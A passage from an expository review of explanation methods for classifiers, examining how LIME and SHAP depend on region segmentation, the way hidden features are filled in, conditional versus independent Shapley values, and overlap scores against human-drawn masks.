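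The Partition Explainer cuts the image in half across its longer side, then cuts the halves in half, and so on. Suppose the classifier gives the cat photograph 0.90, its left half alone 0.20, its right half alone 0.60, and a fully hidden image 0. The right half adds 0.60 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 0.65. The left half likewise gets 0.25. The explainer then splits the right half in two and divides the 0.65 between the pieces. It tests each piece with the left half fully hidden and with the left half fully visible, but never with only part of the left half visible.

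This shortcut gives Owen values, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, which generally differ from Shapley values. It saves a lot of computation, but the number of evaluations still rises quickly. By Rashid and colleagues' recurrence, five full rounds of halving take 682 evaluations and produce 32 rectangles, each 28 by 56 pixels on a 224 by 224 image. Each further round takes about four times as many evaluations as the one before. The explainer therefore splits the rectangles with the largest attributions first, and stops when it reaches single pixels or its limit on evaluations. It divides the value of an unsplit rectangle equally among its pixels, so the finished map has a number for every pixel, even though many were never tested individually.

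Grouping changes the scores as well as the amount of computation. When the patient's file recorded the fever twice, the Shapley value of the cough fell from +1 to −1/3. If the two fever entries form a group, the cough again comes first in half of the permitted orders and gets +1, and each fever entry gets +1/2. Someone who knows that both entries record the same fever would probably prefer this result. On an image, however, the Partition Explainer groups pixels only by geometry, so its first cut splits a cat that sits across the midline into two groups.

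### Malaria cells and human marks

Schallner and colleagues tested whether the choice of superpixel algorithm affects how well LIME agrees with people. They trained a ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on 26,758 images to tell infected from healthy blood cells. It classified 96% of the test images correctly. From the test set they chose 100 infected cells with a single visible sign of malaria and marked that sign by hand. The network classified 85 of these cells as infected. For those 85, they used the Jaccard coefficient to compare the marked area with LIME's most important region.

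| Superpixel algorithm | Mean Jaccard coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact Watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The network and the photographs were the same in every row, so the differences come from the regions. But Schallner and colleagues tuned every algorithm's settings to maximise this score, except in the row for default Quickshift, and they mention no separate images for the tuning. Tuning raised Quickshift's score from 0.52 to 0.89, while switching from tuned Quickshift to Compact Watershed added only 0.09. The ranking therefore reflects the effect of adjusting the regions until the explanations match human marks more than it reflects differences between the algorithms.

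The highest scores are also hard to believe. For a coefficient of 0.98, two areas of 1,000 pixels each must share 990 pixels. A standard deviation of 0.006 (0.01 in the table) means Compact Watershed came about this close on nearly all 85 images, even though it cuts images into small regions of similar size and people drew the marks by hand.

The scores near 1 may be so high because the calculation counted background pixels, those outside both areas, as agreement. It isn't clear from the paper whether it did. If it did, and the sign of malaria fills 2% of the image, an explanation that highlighted nothing would score 0.98, and one that highlighted a patch of the same size in the wrong place would score 0.96. Default Quickshift's 0.52 might then mean mainly that its top region was too big. This is only an inference from the numbers, but the scores near 1 shouldn't count as evidence that LIME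 finds parasites almost perfectly.

Schallner and colleagues expect Compact Watershed to do worse where the important features are large and uneven, and suggest that Felzenszwalb might do best there. They recommend that experts in each field choose the algorithm.

### Scanned documents and a hidden shortcut

Telnoff and colleagues studied the question using scanned office documents, where colour helps little and layout carries much of the meaning. They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scans in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which the network often confused. They compared Quickshift and SLIC with plain grids and with text boxes, the rectangles that text-recognition software draws around text. LIME filled hidden regions with black in every case.

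They ran LIME repeatedly on the same image and measured the rank correlation between runs, which is 1 if every run ranks the regions in the same order of importance. R² measures how well the surrogate model fits the classifier, where 1 means that it reproduces the classifier's outputs exactly. In the insertion and deletion tests by Petsiuk and colleagues, the insertion score should be high and the deletion score low.

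| Regions | Rank correlation between runs | Fit (R²) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, rest of the page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes, rest of the page in a 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
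| Text boxes, rest of the page in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

With Quickshift, two runs on the same page could rank the regions quite differently, and a person who saw only one run couldn't tell. Telnoff and colleagues attribute the better results for text boxes partly to their meaning, but the steadiest explanations came from a 4 by 4 grid, which ignores the page's content and has only 16 unknowns. When they divided the space around the text boxes more finely, the correlation fell below SLIC's, even though the text boxes were still intact. The number of regions seems to matter more for stability than whether a person would recognise them.

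Part of the text boxes' advantage in insertion scores may come from an easier starting image rather than better attributions. Text boxes alone scored 0.76, but the score dropped to 0.18 when the rest of the page became one more region that LIME could hide. If only the text boxes can turn black, as this set-up implies, their insertion test starts with the rest of the page still visible, while the other tests start from a completely black image.

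Many documents in RVL-CDIP carry identification codes typical of their category, which a classifier can use as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work that found networks relying on these codes in 25% to 50% of predictions, and other work in which accuracy dropped substantially when the codes were obscured. A person sorting invoices from budgets wouldn't use these codes, and anyone deploying the classifier would want to know whether it does.

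In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15. With SLIC regions, the code was among the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, and in one it ranked 71st. Someone looking at the SLIC map would have seen larger, vaguer areas of the page highlighted and would probably not have suspected the code.

Telnoff and colleagues explain that SLIC merges a code with the blank paper around it because the code is small. SLIC also sometimes spreads a code over several superpixels, which may be a second cause. Using a shape detector, Garreau and Mardaoui showed that when a shape is split this way, LIME's score for each piece halves with every additional superpixel the shape touches. A weakness of the comparison is that it uses one LIME explanation to judge another. Telnoff and colleagues don't report covering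 the code in those 15 documents to see whether the prediction changed. The earlier experiments with obscured codes make the text-box version more believable, but they concern the collection as a whole.

### Attempts at better regions

One remedy is to let a person draw the regions. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) presents a tool that lets the user outline an object or upload a finished mask. The software then divides the areas inside and outside the outline separately, into as many superpixels as the user wants. In one of the paper's photographs of skin lesions, Quickshift had cut the lesion into only two parts and the healthy skin around it into much smaller ones, so LIME couldn't examine the lesion in any detail. In another, one region contained both lesion and healthy skin.

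Hryniewska and colleagues tested stability by adding noise to ten images of handwritten digits. Strong noise changed LIMEcraft's explanations less than LIME's, while weak noise changed both about equally. The test setup partly explains this advantage, because LIMEcraft kept the same hand-drawn outline of the digit while LIME had to segment the noisy image again. They also asked 20 people to examine an Inception network with both tools. Participants rated LIMEcraft better on every question, with some of the largest differences for the borders of the superpixels, but they were divided on whether they would use it again.

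LIMEcraft also lets the user edit the outlined area and run the classifier again. In one test, a network assigned a 55% probability to "melanocytic nevus", an ordinary mole. Changing the lesion's colour made the network assign 99.8% to a different benign condition. The edit showed that the prediction depended on colour, whereas a heat map can show only that the lesion matters.

The obvious weakness is that people outline what they expect to be important. Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a lesion that the user fails to notice. The identification codes could be missed in the same way, because someone checking an invoice would probably outline the table and the letterhead and leave the code in a leftover region with blank paper.

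In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) replaced the superpixel algorithm with Segment Anything, a large network trained on a huge collection of images to outline objects and their parts. In their method, DSEG-LIME, the network proposes segments for the whole photograph. The software discards those smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, so that a car is the parent of its doors and windscreen. LIME first scores the segments at the top level. If the user wants more detail, the software splits the most important segments into their parts and runs LIME again. Pixels outside every segment join the nearest one.

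In the main test by Knab and colleagues, the photographs had only about 16 regions on average. The researchers kept only the highlighted regions of 50 images, replaced everything else with a background, and tested the convolutional network EfficientNetB4 on the results. The network still gave the right class for 28 images with the new regions, compared with 13 to 18 with the four superpixel algorithms, although the highlighted areas were about equally large. The advantage disappeared in a nearly identical check with a different background, where the network was right on 36 images with the new regions and 33 to 38 with the superpixel algorithms. Results were mixed when the researchers removed regions one after another, from most to least important. With the original LIME, the new regions were not the best on any of the four classifiers, but they did best with three later variants of LIME.

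People had a much clearer preference. Knab and colleagues showed 87 people, most of them recruited on Mechanical Turk, 20 photographs with five explanations each. DSEG-LIME averaged 4.16 out of 5 and received the top rating in 1,042 of 1,740 cases. Felzenszwalb averaged 3.25, SLIC 3.01, Watershed 2.59 and Quickshift 1.99. Participants had to say which images best explained the concept that the network had predicted. For a picture labelled "gorilla", a clean cut-out of a gorilla is the natural answer, even if the network responded to something else. The study therefore measures plausibility, and Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works.

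Segment Anything can also fail completely. In a photograph of a hermit crab on similarly coloured sand, it returned the whole image as one segment, so LIME had nothing to compare. SLIC still produced usable regions on the same image.

Explain Any Concept computes Shapley values for the same kind of segments. Knab and colleagues tested it on a ResNet. Hiding the regions it highlighted changed the prediction in 38 of 50 images, compared with 27 for DSEG-LIME, but the method took 327 seconds per image instead of 8. It also relies on the network's internal layers, so it doesn't work on every classifier.

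LIME can't revise a bad segmentation, however it came about. Rashid and colleagues' method, ShapBPT, keeps the procedure of SHAP's Partition Explainer but replaces the rectangles with a tree that follows the image. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

(colour range)² × area × √perimeter

calculated for the merged region, until one region covers the whole image. (The colour term adds up the squared ranges of the three colour channels.) The explainer then works down the tree, splitting the regions with the largest attributions. An early cut might separate the cat from the sofa, and later cuts might separate its head from its body. The colour term matters most. Without it, the best overlap with human masks fell by 24% in a test on 100 images, while dropping the perimeter cost only 4%.

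Rashid and colleagues ran seven experiments with convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The images included photographs, faces and damaged hazelnuts. ShapBPT generally did better than rectangles and LIME on overlap with the object, insertion and deletion. One experiment used an artificial classifier whose output is the visible share of the object's pixels, so the object's outline is the correct explanation. ShapBPT came closer to that outline than rectangles did with the same number of evaluations. This is good evidence that the tree finds objects efficiently when the classifier uses the whole object evenly, which trained classifiers may not do.

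Twenty graduate students also ranked four explanations for each of four photographs. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and SHAP's rectangles in 6%. ShapBPT's lead over the rectangles was clear, but its leads over Grad-CAM and LIME were not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.079 and 0.092). In conversation, the students said they liked ShapBPT's maps because they were crisp and had little noise.

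### Do object-shaped regions flatter the classifier?

Crisp outlines come from the segmentation, so better regions may only make the maps look more sensible. The superpixel option in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) is an example. The method starts with attributions for individual features, which can produce "highly fragmented image regions". To get a coherent picture, it then selects whole superpixels in which enough of the features score highly. The superpixels make the result tidier but add no information about the classifier.

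LIME's regions can be too coarse to show which features a classifier uses. Suppose a classifier recognises cats by their eyes alone, and the segmentation puts the whole cat into one region. Hiding the region hides the eyes, so LIME highlights the entire cat. The map would match a human reference mask perfectly, with an IoU of 1, but it would look the same if the classifier used the fur or the collar.

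The explanations people prefer may also not be the most faithful ones. In Rashid and colleagues' experiment with a ResNet50, the rectangles that the students liked least scored slightly better than ShapBPT on insertion, though worse on deletion. With a vision transformer called SwinViT, every method except ShapBPT spread importance over the background. Rashid and colleagues treat ShapBPT's more focused maps as an improvement, but such maps would be misleading if the network did use the background. However, ShapBPT also scored best on insertion and deletion in that experiment, so it is less likely that its maps only looked better.

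Object-shaped regions limit which shapes an explanation can highlight, but they don't guarantee a sensible map, because each region's score still depends on the classifier's outputs. If a network has learned to recognise cats by the sofas they sit on, a sofa-shaped region will get the high score, and the mistake will be easier to see than if the score were scattered over many small patches of the sofa.

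Knab and colleagues tested whether the explanations depend on the network being explained. They scrambled a network's parameters, explained the scrambled version, and counted how often the explanation led to a different prediction when they fed it back into the model under analysis. An explanation that looked right regardless of the network would rarely lead to a different prediction. On EfficientNetB4, DSEG-LIME's explanations did so for 38 of 50 images, compared with 30 to 36 for explanations based on superpixels. On a vision transformer, DSEG-LIME did slightly worse than the superpixels, with 84 of 100 images against 86 to 89. Overall, object-shaped regions were no more likely than superpixels to produce explanations that looked right regardless of the network, although no method avoided the problem entirely.

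Such regions do hide which part of an object mattered. Knab and colleagues show a photograph of a cross between a horse and a zebra, which EfficientNetB4 labelled "zebra" with a probability of 0.17. At the top level of the tree, DSEG-LIME highlighted the whole animal. Most people would accept that map, but it would fit the label "horse" equally well. One level down, DSEG-LIME highlighted the regions with zebra-like stripes.

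## How a region or feature is hidden

A convolutional network needs a full grid of numbers, so the software has to fill the regions it hides. No pixel value means "nothing here". Black is 0 in every colour channel, but it is also the colour of a night sky or a black cat. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) list the usual fillings (black, a random colour, noise, a blurred copy) and find no clear justification for treating any of them as neutral.

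### A black cat on a white rug

Suppose a photograph shows a pure black cat on a pure white rug, and the software divides the photograph into two regions, the cat and the rug. The classifier gives the photograph a score of 0.90 for "cat" and gives any blank picture a score of 0.

| Regions shown | Score, hidden regions black | Score, hidden regions white |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and rug | 0.90 | 0.90 |
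| Cat only | 0 | 0.90 |
| Rug only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| *Attribution of the cat* | *0* | *0.90* |
| *Attribution of the rug* | *0.90* | *0* |

In an image of a black cat on a white rug, painting the cat black changes no pixels, so the cat receives zero attribution. Painting the rug black makes the cat invisible, so the rug receives all the attribution. White paint reverses the result. Kernel SHAP and LIME without a penalty give the same attributions, because an additive formula fits the classifier's outputs exactly for either color. Most people would accept the explanation produced with white paint and reject the one produced with black, although the classifier is the same in both.

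By default, LIME fills each superpixel with its mean colour, as Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) explain in *Inpainting Insights*. On this photograph, that would change nothing, so both regions would get 0. Real superpixels contain some texture, so the effect is rarely that extreme. But the pixels in each one have similar colours, so the mean is often close to the original.

Lindl and colleagues show this with a photograph of a band-aid. The classifier's gradients suggested that the band-aid influenced the prediction, but default LIME did not rank it first. They tried eight filling rules, including black, the mean colour of the whole image and the colours of neighbouring superpixels, but none ranked the band-aid first. They add that the outline of a filled superpixel can reveal its content.

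Blurring has a different weakness, which is that it leaves some of the evidence in place. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, took 1,000 photographs of birds, hid each bird in four ways and used an Inception network to identify the species. The network was right on 92.3% of the original photographs. It was still right on 26.4% when they blurred the bird, 13.3% when they greyed it out, 8.9% when a generative model painted over it and 4.4% when they filled it with random noise. Some of these correct answers may come from the background, since a pond makes a duck more likely. In a separate check on 2,000 photographs, the classifier's average confidence in the right class was still 0.32 after they blurred the entire image.

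Noise removed the most evidence in that test, but a patch of noise doesn't resemble anything in an ordinary photograph. A filling has to remove the evidence and also leave a picture that the classifier can handle, and a filling that does one may not do the other. The best colour also depends on the kind of image. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which introduces a SHAP variant for image networks, reports an insertion score of 0.882 with each image's mean colour, 0.875 with grey and 0.786 with black. It attributes most of the drop for black to satellite images.

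### Pictures unlike the training data

A network learns from complete photographs, but LIME tests it on photographs with half of their regions missing. These perturbed samples are out of distribution, meaning they differ systematically from the training data. The network's outputs for them may therefore be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary photographs.

Jain and colleagues measured the problem by removing patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet images and comparing a ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer. With patches blacked out, the ResNet labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. When half of each image was missing, its answers were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the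 image was missing, its answers were already mostly unrelated to what was still visible, even when the least noticeable patches were removed first.

This can put weight on regions that people find irrelevant. If a grey patch anywhere makes "maze" more likely and "cat" less likely, hiding a piece of wall lowers the score for "cat", and the fit gives the wall a positive attribution. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a ResNet-50 recognised a freight car with a probability of 0.83. A grey square over part of the car lowered this to 0.39, and greying out background regions while the car remained visible lowered it to 0.003.

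They also slid a grey square across 1,000 photographs and recorded how much the score changed when the square was outside the box around the object. The average change was 0.09. It fell to 0.04 when an inpainter (a generative model that fills gaps in images) filled the square instead. So roughly half of the surroundings' apparent importance seems to come from the grey square itself. Some of the rest may be real, since classifiers use backgrounds.

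Grey filling also makes LIME's fit noisier. Agarwal and Nguyen found that the network assigned about 20.5% of 100,000 grey LIME samples, made from 200 photographs, to three of its 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). For a photograph of a white dog, nearly every grey sample got a score close to zero, whichever regions were hidden. The regression then has almost no differences in score to fit, so the heat map changes with the random seed.

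The colour used to fill hidden regions mattered just as much in Jain and colleagues' test of LIME. They explained each image with eight fill colours and compared the top regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, two explanations of the same prediction agreed hardly more than two random selections of regions would. They then removed the top regions and counted how often the prediction changed. LIME's explanation of the ResNet did about as well as a random one or one made for a different network. The black patches did so much damage that they hid any difference between good and bad explanations, which is also a reason to be careful with deletion scores for convolutional networks.

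A vision transformer doesn't need hidden regions to be filled in, because it can process any number of patches and the software can leave some out. Jain and colleagues found that the transformer usually kept its prediction even with large parts of the image missing, and that when the prediction changed, the new class was related to the old one. Its LIME explanations were also clearly better than random ones. Part of the advantage comes from the architecture, because a transformer with blacked-out patches still did better than the ResNet, though not as well as one with patches left out.

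Jain and colleagues retrained convolutional networks on images with half the patches blacked out, and the networks improved. LIME's explanations of the retrained ResNet passed the removal test. But retraining produces a different network, so explanations of it may not hold for the original.

Jain and colleagues noticed that LIME's maps for the transformer and the retrained ResNet looked closer to human intuition than those for the standard ResNet, with more weight on the foreground. They judged this by eye and warn that a model might rely on features people would not choose. Retraining could also have changed which features the network uses. Still, the standard ResNet's maps plausibly looked odd because of the black squares rather than the features the network relies on.

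Transformers can also misclassify partly hidden images if the software fills patches instead of leaving them out. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant patches, it switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still fully visible. Their remedy adjusts only the network's outputs. It multiplies the raw class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each, with both chosen so that a partly hidden image gets the same label as the complete one. After this adjustment, the regions that LIME and SHAP picked in the brain scans were better able to sustain the prediction by themselves.

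This takes much less computation than retraining and needs no access to the network's internals. But the attributions then describe the adjusted classifier. The adjustment also uses the original label as the target for every training sample, even when the black patches cover the tumour and "healthy" might be a reasonable answer.

### Inpainting: LIME-G and LILI

Agarwal and Nguyen's LIME-G keeps LIME's regions and regression and changes only what replaces the hidden regions. An inpainter called DeepFill-v1 fills them with plausible content based on the visible parts of the photograph. Agarwal and Nguyen compared LIME-G with grey-filled LIME on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 photographs of places, using a separate ResNet-50 for each collection. Each explanation used 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples.

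To test localisation, they drew a box around the highlighted area and counted an error if the box's IoU with ImageNet's box for the object was below 0.5. LIME-G reduced the error rate from 28.05% to 26.55%, a difference of about 30 photographs. The deletion score, where lower is better, fell from 0.136 to 0.117 on ImageNet and from 0.192 to 0.158 on Places. The deletion result is more convincing because the test blanks pixels with a constant value, which gives inpainting no obvious advantage. LIME and LIME-G did about equally well on the saliency metric, which crops the photograph to the highlighted area and rewards small crops that the classifier still recognises.

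LIME-G's largest gain over LIME was in stability. Agarwal and Nguyen explained 1,000 ImageNet photographs five times each with new random samples and compared the heat maps. With 50 superpixels, the rank correlation was 0.57 for LIME and 0.67 for LIME-G. With 150, it was 0.16 for LIME and 0.38 for LIME-G, but they used only 500 samples per explanation, which left very little data for each region. The images on which LIME-G was less stable than LIME were mostly of birds and other medium-sized objects.

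Inpainting failed badly when the hidden region was the background. When DeepFill had to fill in the surroundings from only the image of a bird, it added feathers and beaks to the scene. LIME hides regions at random, so some of its samples would require much the same kind of inpainting.

Lindl and colleagues' LILI, from July 2026, uses a newer inpainter, LaMa, and enlarges every hidden region by a few pixels before inpainting. Without this margin, superpixel borders often leave a thin rim of the object visible, and LaMa can rebuild the object from it. In one photograph, LaMa painted three hidden rose hips back in. With an 8-pixel margin, the rose hips disappeared and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

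The comparison used an InceptionV3 network and ImageNet photographs. Lindl and colleagues checked how realistic the perturbed samples were by computing the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the network's internal responses to the samples with its responses to real photographs. A low value means that the two sets of responses are similar.

| Measure | LIME, mean colour | LIME-G | LILI |
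|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency metric, best margin (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.74 | −1.82 |
| Agreement between ten runs (1 is perfect) | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | about 9 | about 12 |

LILI's samples were far more realistic, but its explanations were only slightly better. The saliency scores come from 100 photographs, and they varied much more from photograph to photograph than the averages did from method to method. Lindl and colleagues also chose the best margin using those same photographs. With an 8-pixel margin, LILI did worse than LIME-G.

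LIME-G's FID is surprising because, by this measure, its inpainted samples were less natural than flat patches of colour. The stability result also contradicts Agarwal and Nguyen's. This could be because the two studies used different networks, implementations of the inpainter, numbers of samples or measures of agreement, or because the 2019 study compared inpainting with grey instead of the superpixel's mean colour. Lindl and colleagues suggest that inpainting is less stable because the filling of one region depends on which others are missing, while a region's mean colour is always the same.

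An inpainter's own biases also affect the explanation. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which removes objects from scenes to see how descriptions change, warns that the filling reflects the inpainter's priors and that a generative model may alter things outside the gap. Its main result held when a second inpainter of a different type made the images. Repeating the test with a different type of inpainter would be a sensible check for heat maps too.

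### Hiding a column of a table

For tabular data, LIME's software first sorts each numerical column's values into bins. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) describes the default as four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. For every perturbed sample, LIME picks a bin at random in each column, independently of the other columns, and draws a value from it. The sample's list has a one for each column whose bin matches the original record's and a zero for the rest.

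With four bins, a column keeps its original bin only a quarter of the time, whereas image LIME keeps half of the regions. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that the resulting samples resemble the whole dataset more than the neighbourhood of one record, and that LIME relies on its proximity weights to compensate. LIME also scores the bin that a value falls in, not the exact value. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows an explanation of a house-price model in which a low value of one neighbourhood statistic raised the predicted price. Two nearly identical records can fall on opposite sides of a bin's edge and get different explanations. Other implementations of LIME choose their bins differently or don't use bins.

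SHAP usually takes its replacement values from a set of background records that the user supplies. To find the output when only the patient's temperature is known, the software copies that temperature into every background record, runs the model on each and averages the results. The attributions then explain the difference between the patient's output and the background average, so they depend on the choice of background. If everyone in the background has a fever, SHAP gives a patient's fever no credit, just as a black cat gets none when the filling is black.

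*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of defining a missing column, including fixed values, random draws from each column separately and draws that depend on the values in the known columns. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts, explanations based on any of the eight led to no more accurate decisions than having no explanation, though they made people more confident.

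### Independent or conditional?

Suppose a model returns 1 if a patient has a fever and 0 otherwise. The data also includes whether each patient took fever tablets, but the model doesn't use this. Half of all patients have a fever. Tablets were taken by 90% of patients with a fever and 10% of those without one. The output to be explained is for a patient who has a fever and took tablets.

When only the tablets are known, the model's output can be estimated in two ways. The *independent* method, also called marginal or interventional, fills in the fever with values from all patients, whether or not they took tablets, and gives 0.5. The *conditional* or observational method uses values only from patients who took tablets, and gives 0.9.

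| Known columns | Output, independent reading | Output, conditional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fever only | 1 | 1 |
| Tablets only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| *Attribution of fever* | *0.5* | *0.3* |
| *Attribution of tablets* | *0* | *0.2* |

Under the conditional reading, the tablets add 0.4 if they come first and nothing if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.2. If the two columns were exact copies, each would get 0.25. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the case of exact copies to argue against the conditional reading.

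They argue that the entries in the record cause the program's output, however fevers and tablets are related in the outside world. Changing the tablets entry by hand would never change the output, so that entry's attribution should be 0. Sundararajan and Najmi defend the same requirement.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) disagree in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warning that treating columns as independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. They take an attribution to measure how much the expected output changes when someone learns an entry, and learning that a patient took fever tablets makes a fever much more likely. Treating columns as independent can also combine entries that never occur together, such as a toddler's height and an adult's weight. A complex model may produce strange outputs for such records, as the ResNet did for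 black squares.

The SHAP paper used the conditional reading to define missing columns but approximated it with the independent one, because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider the software right and the theory behind it wrong. Researchers still disagree. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats the conditional reading as standard and looks for better ways to estimate it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent versions of TreeSHAP, the form of SHAP for decision trees, use the independent reading by default.

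In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The conditional reading still gave body mass index credit, because it is correlated with columns the model did use. This credit would mislead someone who wants to know what the model computes, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a lender's model has reconstructed a sensitive column from the others. Chen and colleagues point out that a simple check of correlations could also find this.

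They also ran one experiment in favour of each reading. In the first, they took records from a lending site and simulated changing each applicant's highest-attribution entries to the average value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they picked the entries by the independent reading. This was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the independent attribution is exactly the change in log-odds that such an edit produces. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional reading found more of the 40, because it shared credit among correlated genes when the model used only some of them. But this depended on the model, and the independent reading was better at this task with a different kind of regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

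*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third reading, which follows the direction of cause and effect. A fever leads people to take tablets and not the reverse, so the tablets would again get 0. A column the model doesn't read could still get credit if it caused the fever.

Image fillings involve the same choice. A fixed grey doesn't depend on the visible part of the photograph, but an inpainter's filling does, which brings LIME-G and LILI closer to the conditional reading. Suppose a classifier uses only a cat's face. If the face is hidden and the body is visible, a good inpainter may paint a new face, and the score stays high. If the body is hidden too, it may paint an empty sofa, and the score drops. The body then gets credit, as the tablets did, although the classifier never uses it. The resulting map would cover the whole cat and match a human reference mask better than a faithful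 map, which would cover only the face. LILI's margin works against this by removing clues from which the inpainter could rebuild the object, but it can't remove the rest of the cat.

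## Comparing explanations with regions that people mark

How well a LIME or SHAP map matches a human reference mask depends on what people had to mark, which score the researchers used and which network they explained.

### How people make the masks

The easiest mask to obtain is the outline of the whole object, because photo collections such as PASCAL VOC already include outlines. With this mask, the pixels in a cat's tail and face count equally, even though the person who traced the outline never claimed that the tail was important.

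*A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018) asked people about importance directly. Ten participants used a stylus and tablet to mark 100 ImageNet photographs, circling the area most important for recognising the object, or the part without which they could not recognise it. The second criterion resembles LIME's procedure.

Adding up the ten drawings gives a graded mask, in which a pixel that nine people circled counts more than one that three people circled. Mohseni and Ragan then trimmed every drawing to the exact outline of the object to correct for unsteady hands. The trimming also deleted any background that participants circled on purpose. If several people thought the water helped them recognise a ship, the mask would not show that, and an explanation that highlighted the water would lose points.

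*Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) describes a larger collection, with 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 100 from ImageNet. Ten workers on Mechanical Turk marked each photograph, this time with a mouse. They were told to lasso the "salient area(s)" that explain the object, and they tended to choose the faces of living things. A heat map that covers a cat's whole body can therefore match the cat's outline well but the graded mask less well.

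Researchers can also record which parts of a picture people use, instead of asking them what they consider important. In a study cited by Mohseni and colleagues, participants answered questions about blurred pictures by sharpening the parts they needed to see. Medical images need experts, since most people couldn't mark a tumour in a tissue sample. Experts may disagree, and a mask drawn by only one of them doesn't show this.

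### Measuring overlap

Suppose a photograph is divided into 100 equal cells. The object fills 20 of them, and the explanation marks 30, 12 of which lie on the object.

| | On the object | Off the object |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by the explanation | 12 | 18 |
| Not marked | 8 | 62 |

Precision is the share of the area marked by the explanation that lies on the object, 12/30 = 0.40. Recall is the share of the object that the explanation marks, 12/20 = 0.60. The two areas together cover 38 cells, so the IoU is 12/38 = 0.32.

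Marking the whole photograph would raise an explanation's recall to 1, but its precision and IoU would drop to 0.20. Marking 30 cells at random would put about 6 on the object, for a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.30 and an IoU of about 0.14. The explanation in the example therefore does better than chance, though most of what it marks is background.

If the background counts, the explanation and the mask agree on 74 of the 100 cells, the 12 that both include and the 62 that both leave out. But an explanation with no marks at all would agree with the mask on 80. The same problem may have inflated Schallner and colleagues' scores for malaria cells.

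All these scores are computed from a yes or no for each part of the image, but heat maps and summed masks have many levels. Researchers can convert them with a threshold, but the score can change with the threshold they choose. Mohseni and colleagues avoided setting one by using the mean absolute error, the average difference between the map and the mask when both run from 0 to 1. If nine of ten people circled the cat's eye and the map gives it 0.5, each pixel there contributes an error of 0.4.

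Background can also make the mean absolute error misleadingly low. In the example, the map and the mask differ on 26 of 100 cells, so averaging over all cells gives an error of 0.26, which is equivalent to the 74% agreement. Mohseni and colleagues write that a map with no overlap gets an error of 1. If a 30-cell map missed the 20-cell object entirely, however, an average over the whole photograph would be only 0.5, so they may have left out pixels that neither the map nor the mask covers. In that case, the error in the example is 26/38 = 0.68, which equals 1 minus the IoU.

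They also split the error into a false-positive error, for attribution outside the object, and a false-negative error, for what the map misses inside it. If each is an average over its own area, the example has a false-positive error of 18/80 = 0.23 and a false-negative error of 8/20 = 0.40. The false-positive error is smaller, even though the explanation wrongly marked more cells than it missed, because the background is four times as large as the object.

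### Measuring the strongest point

The pointing game checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object. The score is the share of images where it does, so the size and shape of the highlighted area don't affect it. The energy version measures what share of the map's total positive attribution falls inside a box around the object.

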